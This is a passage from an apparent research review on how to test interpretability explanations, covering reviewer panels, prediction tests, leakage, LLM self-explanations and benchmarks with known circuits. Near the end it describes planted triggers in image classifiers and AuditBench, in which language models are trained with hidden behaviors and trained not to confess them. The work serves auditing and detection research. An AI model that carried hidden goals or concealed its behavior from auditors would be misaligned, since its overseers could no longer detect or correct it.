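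Suggested labels could also mislead a reviewer. One reviewer read the suggestion "missing" before reading a feature's passages, looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. Later, the reviewer noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the idea in other words, and accepted the label. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two reviewers usually formed their own hypothesis first and did not have to reverse decisions this way. Three people are too few to establish a general rule, and in this example the suggestion led the reviewer to reject a good label rather than accept a bad one.

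Kim and colleagues measured the reviewers' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on 233 features with reference verdicts from one of the researchers, who had consulted Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and weights the five verdicts equally.

| Source of the verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One reviewer | 0.37 to 0.41 |
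| Two reviewers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three reviewers | 0.62 |

Most of this improvement came from using more human verdicts, rather than from voting. Each reviewer reached a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and software extended those verdicts to the rest. The 233 reference features were the ones that at least one reviewer had judged by hand, so combining the three sessions replaced the software's guesses with human verdicts. The verdicts each reviewer reached by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, about the same as the whole group's score. Only 33 features had verdicts from two or more people, and voting on those produced a net gain of nine correct verdicts.

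The reviewers caught 67% to 87% of the features that had no coherent pattern, counting the verdicts that software had extended. The automated scores caught 10% and rated most of the other incoherent features as well explained. But the reviewers also accepted fewer of the good labels, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the scores. The reference verdicts reflect one researcher's judgment, so these figures measure agreement with another expert rather than accuracy about the model.

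### What a larger panel corrects

A panel can average out mistakes that differ between its members. Suppose each judge estimates how much more faithful one explanation is than another, in points. Each estimate is wrong by b + e, where b is a bias that all the judges share and e is the judge's own error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If these individual errors are independent, the average of n judges has

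expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With b = 1 and σ = 2, this is 1 + 4 = 5 for one judge, 2 for four judges and 1.25 for sixteen. It never falls below 1 however many judges take part, because they all share the bias.

A large panel can choose the wrong explanation more often than a single judge does. In the loan example, explanation A cites only low income, while explanation B adds the recent move and is the faithful one. Suppose B deserves half a point more than A, but every judge's taste for short explanations adds one point to A. On average, the judges will score A half a point higher. If their individual errors follow a bell curve and a single judge prefers A about 60% of the time, the average of sixteen judges will favor A about 84% of the time, and the average of a hundred will favor it more than 99% of the time.

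Judges who influence one another lose some of the benefit of numbers. If any two judges' individual errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

expected squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.5, sixteen judges have an expected squared error of about 3.1, slightly worse than the 3 for two independent judges.

In the DECODE study, the reviewers differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. Averaging can reduce these differences, but nobody measured whether the reviewers also shared a preference for simple labels. Mixing kinds of expertise might help. A loan officer, a data scientist and a specialist in the tool would probably expect different things from the loan model, so their biases could partly cancel out, though all three might still like short explanations.

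### Designing the review

The simplest safeguard is to have each judge record a verdict before seeing other judges' verdicts or a label suggested by a language model. This should keep the judges' errors more independent. Morrison and colleagues collected a first answer from everyone, which let them see who changed their mind, but they had no comparison group that skipped this step. The DECODE reviewers who looked at the evidence first seemed to avoid anchoring, though they had chosen that order themselves. Neither study tested experimentally whether independent first judgments help.

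Blind review hides which tool or team produced an explanation, so judges can't rely on its reputation. In Kaur and colleagues' study, one data scientist trusted SHAP because a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a form of blinding with their annotators, who might otherwise have looked harder for patterns in a direction's top sentences than in random ones. But blinding doesn't correct a preference for simplicity, because judges can still see how simple an explanation is. None of the studies in this section compared blind review with open review.

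Researchers have tried seeded false explanations more directly. The organizer mixes in explanations known to be false and counts how many the judges accept. Kaur and colleagues did this with the rearranged names in their survey. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons given for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases. Experts checked that the shuffled reasons weren't plausible by accident, and the doctors using them did not know they were false. The researchers measured the effect on the doctors' doses and confidence, rather than asking them to pick out the false reasons.

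Seeding shows how strongly a panel's approval indicates that an explanation is true, although it doesn't by itself make the judges more accurate. Suppose a panel accepts 80% of true explanations and 60% of seeded false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. An explanation that started with a 50% chance of being true would rise only to 57%. The seeds need to be as subtle as real errors, because a panel that catches a completely reversed ranking may still miss a label that is wrong in one detail.

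A stricter rule would require each judge to search for a counterexample before accepting an explanation. For explanation A, the judge would look for someone with a high income whom the loan model refuses, and any of the 100 recent movers would do. The refusal would disprove A, whatever the judge thinks of its style. One of the DECODE reviewers asked for a similar way to test explanations, by typing in new text and seeing whether a feature responded, but the interface did not offer it. None of these studies tested the rule. Its success would depend on which cases judges try. A loan officer who expects lenders to care about income and debt might try many unusual incomes before thinking to change the address.

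## Testing explanations by asking people to predict the model

A researcher can ask people to use an explanation to predict what the model will do, instead of asking what they think of the explanation. These tests can detect differences that ratings miss. When Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct, the accuracy of people's predictions fell much more than their ratings did.

The experiments in this section used explanations of working models, so they provide direct evidence about interpretability outputs, but only some varied how simple the explanations were.

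### How a prediction test works

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward and counterfactual simulation, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned both into procedures that later researchers adapted. Their forward test had four phases:

1. People studied 16 training cases, each with the correct answer and the model's output.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
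3. They went back to the training cases, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again, without explanations of those cases.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the edits themselves, but collecting many answers is easier when people only have to predict.

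In both tests, the score is a gain over a control:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The control matters because some models are easy to predict even without an explanation. If people are right 80% of the time with an explanation and 78% of the time without one, the explanation has added two percentage points.

Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after they saw explanations, so some of the improvement in their predictions could have come from practice. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by putting different people in each condition.

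### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose the bank's software attaches a reason to every decision, such as "refused because income is too low". Anyone who sees this note during the test can predict the refusal without understanding the model, a problem researchers call leakage. It affects explanations of individual cases, but not general rules like explanation A (the loan model refuses applicants with low incomes), which don't mention a particular applicant.

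Real tools often leak the model's answer. LIME, which approximates a model's behavior near one input with a few weighted features, also prints the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the training cases in their forward test. Colin and colleagues also hid explanations during the test. They imagine a heatmap that only encodes the model's answer. People who saw it during the test could predict perfectly without learning anything about the model.

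Counterfactual tests are less exposed to the problem, because the explanation concerns an input whose output people already know.

When the explanation has to stay visible, researchers can adjust the score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had a language model play the part of the human predictor. They counted an explanation as leaking if the predictor could guess the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

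adjusted gain = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 don't help. The ordinary gain is 36 points, but the adjusted gain is 20.

By this measure, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time on a set of questions about pairs of sentences. People naturally mention a conclusion when they explain it, so leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. But at 97%, the three explanations in every hundred that don't leak determine half of the adjusted score, so a small sample would give an unstable result.

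### Cases that tell two explanations apart

The result of a prediction test also depends on which cases it includes. Suppose one group reads explanation A, and another reads explanation B, which adds that the loan model refuses people who have recently moved home. Each group predicts the model's decisions on 20 random applications. A and B disagree about 10% of applications, so an average test contains two that can tell them apart. The chance that it contains none is

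0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

In about one test in eight, careful readers of A and B would both get full marks. On average, A's readers would get 18 right and B's readers 20, so a few careless mistakes could hide the difference.

The researcher could instead take ten cases from the 100 disputed applications and ten from the other 900. B's readers would still get 20 right, but A's readers would get only 10. This doesn't mean that A is wrong half the time. To estimate A's accuracy for ordinary applicants, the researcher has to weight the two groups by their real sizes:

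0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

To choose cases this way, the researcher has to know where A and B disagree. This is easy to find by comparing their predictions, even without knowing the model's rule, but it requires having both explanations. The disputed group also leaves out cases that would reveal a mistake A and B share, because both make the same wrong prediction there.

Counterfactual tests raise the same issue. Suppose the model accepts an applicant with a high income, and a researcher asks what it would do if she had moved house last month. A's readers will predict that the model still accepts her, while B's readers will predict that it refuses her. A researcher who edited only incomes would never find this difference between the explanations.

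Another approach, used in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), is to test each explanation on edited cases that its own claims address. This measures precision (whether the claims hold) but not generality (how much of the model's behavior they cover). A's claim about low incomes would have perfect precision, because the model refuses all 300 of those applicants, but it would cover only 300 of the 400 refusals, so coverage needs to be measured as well.

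A control group that sees no explanation would reveal another weakness of A. Suppose people in this group assume that a lender refuses applicants with low incomes, and work out the threshold from the training cases. They will be right about 90% of applicants, the same as A's readers. A therefore adds nothing to their accuracy, while B adds ten percentage points. People may give high ratings to an explanation that repeats what they already believe, even though it can't improve their predictions.

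### Which explanations helped people

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME; Anchor, which finds a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's output; prototypes, which show a similar training example; decision boundaries, which show edits that would change the output; and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

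| Explanation | Movie reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

Only LIME on census data clearly helped people predict the model. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also helped in the counterfactual tests, by 9.5 points. The two groupings involve 20 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance, so both results are tentative. The margins of error are also wide, so some of the other explanations may have helped.

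People gave the composite explanation some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them predict the model. More generally, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

A short explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. In one failure, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". After an edit that replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, the model classified the review as negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave readers no basis for predicting the new classification.

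Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people, and tested six kinds of heatmap. Participants saw five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. The score was a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

In the first task, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. People trained without heatmaps averaged 62% accuracy, while those trained with the best method, Grad-CAM, averaged 82%, for a score of 1.34. Three of the six methods reliably helped. A control group shown heatmaps unrelated to the model scored 0.95, so extra attention to the pictures doesn't explain the benefit. Three methods also helped in a task with two families of leaves, but none helped people predict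 when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed with the foxes because heatmaps show only which parts of an image influenced the model. If they highlight the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters.

Simplicity may have helped in the husky task. Colin and colleagues estimated each heatmap's complexity by how far a computer could compress it, and the method with the simplest heatmaps was also the most useful. The leaf task showed no clear pattern. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people tried to work out models' outputs by hand, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. People therefore have good reason to want simple explanations, as long as simplifying them hasn't removed what people need.

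Colin and colleagues also ran an erasure test of faithfulness, deleting pixels instead of words. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people than methods that did poorly, and were perhaps less useful.

### Tests that simplify the explanation first

Some explanations are too complicated for a short experiment. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods with 950 people and had to simplify two of the methods. One of these, ProtoTree, identifies birds using a tree of 511 decisions, and each bird passes through up to ten of them. Participants made only the last two decisions.

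Colin and colleagues object that simplifying explanations before testing them makes comparisons unfair, because a test should measure their complexity too. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE hid the numbers showing how strongly each example image influenced the model. The simplification was probably necessary, but the scores apply only to the simplified explanations. A bank that tested the full tool on its own staff might get worse results.

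Even so, people found the task hard. They saw four possible answers for a photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they saw a single answer with its heatmap, they believed 72% of the model's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones.

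In another part of the study, people had to identify the model's own answer. One model, BagNet, always chooses the answer with the most strongly activated heatmap, so the heatmaps contained the full answer. But leakage inflates a score only if people can read the answer in the explanation, and they identified BagNet's answer only 50% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong.

### Prior beliefs about what a model will do

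People can predict a model's answers well without understanding the model, because a good model usually gives the answer they would give. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested for this by using a bad model as well as a good one.

Both models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by picking out words from them. The good model gave the right answer about 75% of the time. The researchers trained the bad one to find the last word of the question and return its first appearance in the passage. Asked when a Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded" instead of "9th century".

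For each question, participants marked the words they expected the model to choose and then saw its real answer. Some also saw the ten words that most influenced the model's answer, according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly, excluding the first 15 questions, which were practice.

| Model | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
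|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Bad model | 16% | 58% | 69% |

When asked to predict the bad model without explanations, people gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they kept seeing the model do something else. Integrated gradients and plain gradients both helped a lot, but integrated gradients helped more with the good model and plain gradients helped more with the bad one. A researcher who tested only a good model would therefore have chosen integrated gradients, the method that was worse at revealing strange behavior.

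The remedy is to include models and cases that behave unexpectedly. González and colleagues also added misleading sentences that cause errors in models but not in people. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true answer every time. Colin and colleagues did something similar with their huskies and foxes.

González and colleagues disagree with Hase and Bansal about hiding explanations at test, arguing that people can't learn a model's habits from a few examples and so fall back on their own beliefs when the explanations disappear. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants did say they found it hard to remember what they had learned. But if the explanations stay visible, the ten highlighted words may include the model's answer, and someone could find it there without discovering the rule. The choice probably depends on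 whether future users will see an explanation for each case.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Researchers now use counterfactual tests to check the prose explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. A second language model, the predictor, then tried to work out, with and without the explanation, what the first would answer about another patient who differed in one or two details.

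The test covered 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with five language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80% corrects ten of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, a normalized gain of 33%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so explanations helped people predict every model. It averaged 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

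Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. Small models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle is simple and coherent, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have little reason to doubt it.

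Some errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that knew each model's most likely answers would have reached a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for the explanations, so this inconsistency doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

### Whether people benefit as much as models do

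Mayne and colleagues used no human predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, but raised their average confidence in predicting GPT-4 from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

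The written comments help explain this. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the next question. Some people relied instead on a convincing detail that didn't matter. One person, for example, read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

In the same study, language models acting as judges gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over the models they were predicting, a weaker judge improved by about 31 points and a stronger one by about 15. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the human result, because the judges could apparently decline to guess, while people had to answer. The judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so a language model is a doubtful substitute for a human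 reader. It may also ignore the explanation and work from its own knowledge of how models behave, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as bypassing the explanation.

The results also vary between tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models helped five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit. After training to explain themselves better, the models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

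The normalized gain can fall even when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave in line with its explanations. The accuracy of a predictor that saw no explanation then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanation to add. This could affect other comparisons that use the score, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has already applied to models' step-by-step reasoning. Reporting accuracy with and without the explanation, along with the gain, would make such a change visible.

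### Right predictions for the wrong reason

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a rule might attribute a loan model's rejections to missing landlines when the model actually rejects people who moved recently. If the applicants without landlines were exactly those who had recently moved, a test on real applications could not reveal the error, however many it included. The researcher would have to test the model on an invented applicant who had recently moved and had a landline.

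Invented cases can be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's edited movie reviews, for example, included the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". Mayne and colleagues criticize artificial edits for this reason and use real records instead. Real records are more natural, but they preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict the model's behavior well. A thorough test would probably need real cases to measure how well an explanation predicts ordinary behavior and invented cases to separate causes that usually occur together.

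Mayne and colleagues also looked for false reasons by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's reasoning, so its explanation was a guess about why someone would answer that way. The substitutes produced normalized gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations.

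The models' own explanations were reliably better than outsiders' guesses in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But an outsider's guess provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving a sensible reason for the answer, which doesn't require reporting what happened inside the model, so the test can still reward plausibility.

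### From predictions to decisions

People usually want to know when to rely on a model rather than to predict it for its own sake, and an explanation that helps them predict it may not help them decide when to rely on it. Similarly, in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people's preferences did not carry over between the two tasks.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Every version of the model made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

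In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model, and those who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. The simpler model was therefore easier to understand. But people who saw the two-fact formula followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without a formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, because the model's estimates for these were better than their own.

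The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the formula contained everything they needed to spot it.

A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

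Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. That may be right, but the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which isn't much to take in. People may also find a price more convincing when they can see how the model arrived at it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and both are consistent with the finding that drawing attention to the unusual rooms helped.

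The loan model could pass a prediction test and still have the same problem. An auditor who has read explanation B can predict all 400 refusals, but may accept the rule about moving home because it is clear and the model applies it consistently. To find out whether B improves decisions, a researcher would give auditors applications that included some from creditworthy people who had recently moved. The auditors would decide each case themselves before seeing the model's decision. The researcher would then count the wrongful refusals they overturned and compare that number with the number overturned by auditors who had no explanation.

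## Testing explanations on models whose workings are known

A prediction test shows whether an explanation matches a model's outputs. It can fail to catch an explanation that predicts the outputs correctly but gives the wrong reason for them. A researcher who knows how the model works can check the reason too. For example, if they know that a loan model refuses people who have recently moved, they can tell that an explanation mentioning only income is incomplete, even if raters like it.

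Nobody knows the full workings of an ordinary neural network, so researchers test explanations on models they have built or modified themselves. They compile a program into a network's weights, train a network to contain a chosen circuit, or train a shortcut, a trigger or a hidden behavior into an existing model. Most of these studies used real interpretability tools on working networks, so they provide direct evidence about the tools, but few involved human judges.

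### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own place in the activations, translates each step into a piece of the network, and sets the weights directly, without training.

One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the network's two main variables take these values:

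| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x's so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

One layer fills in the first row, and a later layer averages it over the letters read so far. Of the 14 numbers in each activation, 12 represent the input and two hold these variables, so a researcher knows exactly where to find each variable.

Suppose a tool's explanation of this network is "it detects the letter x". The explanation is short and plausible, and it correctly describes one of the two variables. But the network outputs 1/3 at the letter "c", which a detector of x would never do, so a researcher can mark the explanation as incomplete.

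Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables overlap, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same numbers. A tool might succeed on a compiled network only because of this tidiness.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a program, so that the circuits would be known and the weights more natural. Their method relies on swapping activations between two inputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a swap with addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a person carries a one, while in 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If a network works the same way, replacing its "carry" activation during the first sum with the activation from the second should change its answer from 42 to 32.

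During training, Gupta and colleagues make the same swap in the program and in the network, and reward the network for giving the same output as the program. An older version of this method swapped only the parts of the network that had a role in the program, which left the other parts free to influence the output. When Gupta and colleagues tested networks trained this way, they found that many of these other parts did influence it, so the networks gave the right answers but did not work as their designers intended.

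The stricter version also swaps the parts that have no role and penalizes any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained 86 networks with it, and the 16 main ones passed both kinds of check on every validation example. However, the output sometimes changed when they set the unused parts to zero instead of swapping them. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

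Methods that looked equally good in earlier tests can perform differently on networks whose circuits are known. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no significant difference between two circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the 16 main networks, ACDC was clearly better, with a randomly drawn ACDC score being higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. But the strict training left the networks with very small gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes), which subnetwork probing depends on. Part of ACDC's advantage may therefore come from how the researchers built the networks.

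### What a circuit benchmark rewards

MIB compares circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models and on one network with a known circuit. For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues have to use a proxy. They keep only a proportion k of the model's connections, measure how much of its behavior the remaining circuit reproduces, f(k), and repeat this for circuits of many sizes:

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

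A method scores close to 0 if even its small circuits behave like the full model. The score therefore favors small circuits only when they reproduce the model's behavior, which most raters cannot check.

For the network with a known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The table compares the two scores on the same task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

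| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined approximation (integrated gradients) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The method with the best proxy score did worse than random choice when tested against a known answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it used fewer examples and tested connections one at a time, even though their effects combine. A good proxy score therefore can't replace a test against a known answer, although this result comes from a single small network and doesn't show that the proxy is wrong about GPT-2.

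A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried one in an addition problem. In the best layer, swaps produced the expected answer up to 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. Either the methods didn't find the variable or the models don't add the way people learn to at school. Carrying the one is the kind of simple, familiar explanation that a reader would accept without a test. Across the tasks, a method trained with the proposed variables did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

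Later entries have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that circuit finding improved when entries combined several methods and when they discarded components with unstable effects. Methods that allow nonlinear relationships did substantially better at locating variables.

### When a swap creates the mechanism it finds

Swapping activations can itself mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

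hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first has no effect, and the second is always zero.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores its input in an equal mixture of the first two hidden numbers. The input is 1, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). The researcher replaces the mixture with its value for an input of 5, which changes the hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as the researcher predicted. But the swap worked only by switching on the second number, which is always 0 when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues found what they consider real cases of this in GPT-2.

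In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for the problem by removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output and repeating the swap. Wu and colleagues apply this check to the third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the input. The output is then 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the correct answer. They also argue that one computation can have several valid descriptions.

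Their criticism of the check seems right, but the theory about the first two numbers still doesn't describe what the network normally does. Anyone can confirm this by reading this network's weights, but in a large network, a successful swap may be consistent with more than one explanation.

### Shortcuts that people don't know about

Researchers can also plant a mechanism in an otherwise ordinary model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, altered the training images for one category by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model trained on these images can learn to recognize the category by the alteration instead of the content, as a hospital's model might learn to rely on a tag in the corner of an X-ray.

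The researchers first checked whether each model had taken the shortcut. They added the tag, stripes or blur to images that the model had placed in other categories, and counted how often it switched to the target category. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

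| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, normal model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned people to reject the faulty models. That is fair, since no median in that group fell below the middle of the scale. But heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median by a point, so they raised some doubt. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty models.

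Heatmaps also produced false alarms. In dog photographs with an added tag, the heatmaps for normal models closely resembled the heatmap that a model relying only on the tag should produce. The similarity scores were 0.73 to 0.81, and the researchers treat scores above 0.75 as high. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have a simple, plausible explanation, that the model relied on the tag, but it would be false.

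*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Because it relies on a computed score, it is better evidence of what information the explanations contain than of whether people would notice that information.

### Rediscovering planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the model label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of wood grain. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the model label an image "cicada".

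The researchers tested nine tools that generate or assemble images meant to make the model give a chosen answer. If a tool works, its images for "cicada" should look something like the trigger, a fork. One thousand people tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people saw each tool's images, and another hundred saw the images from all nine tools together.

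No single tool got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing all the images together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also tried 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

The smiley patch changed the model's answer 96% of the time, but the fork did so only 31% of the time. "A fork makes the model answer 'cicada'" is therefore a simplification, even though the researchers planted that trigger themselves. An answer key should also state how often each trigger works.

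### Language models with hidden behaviors

Researchers can plant behaviors in language models that are harder to describe than a patch. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess its behavior.

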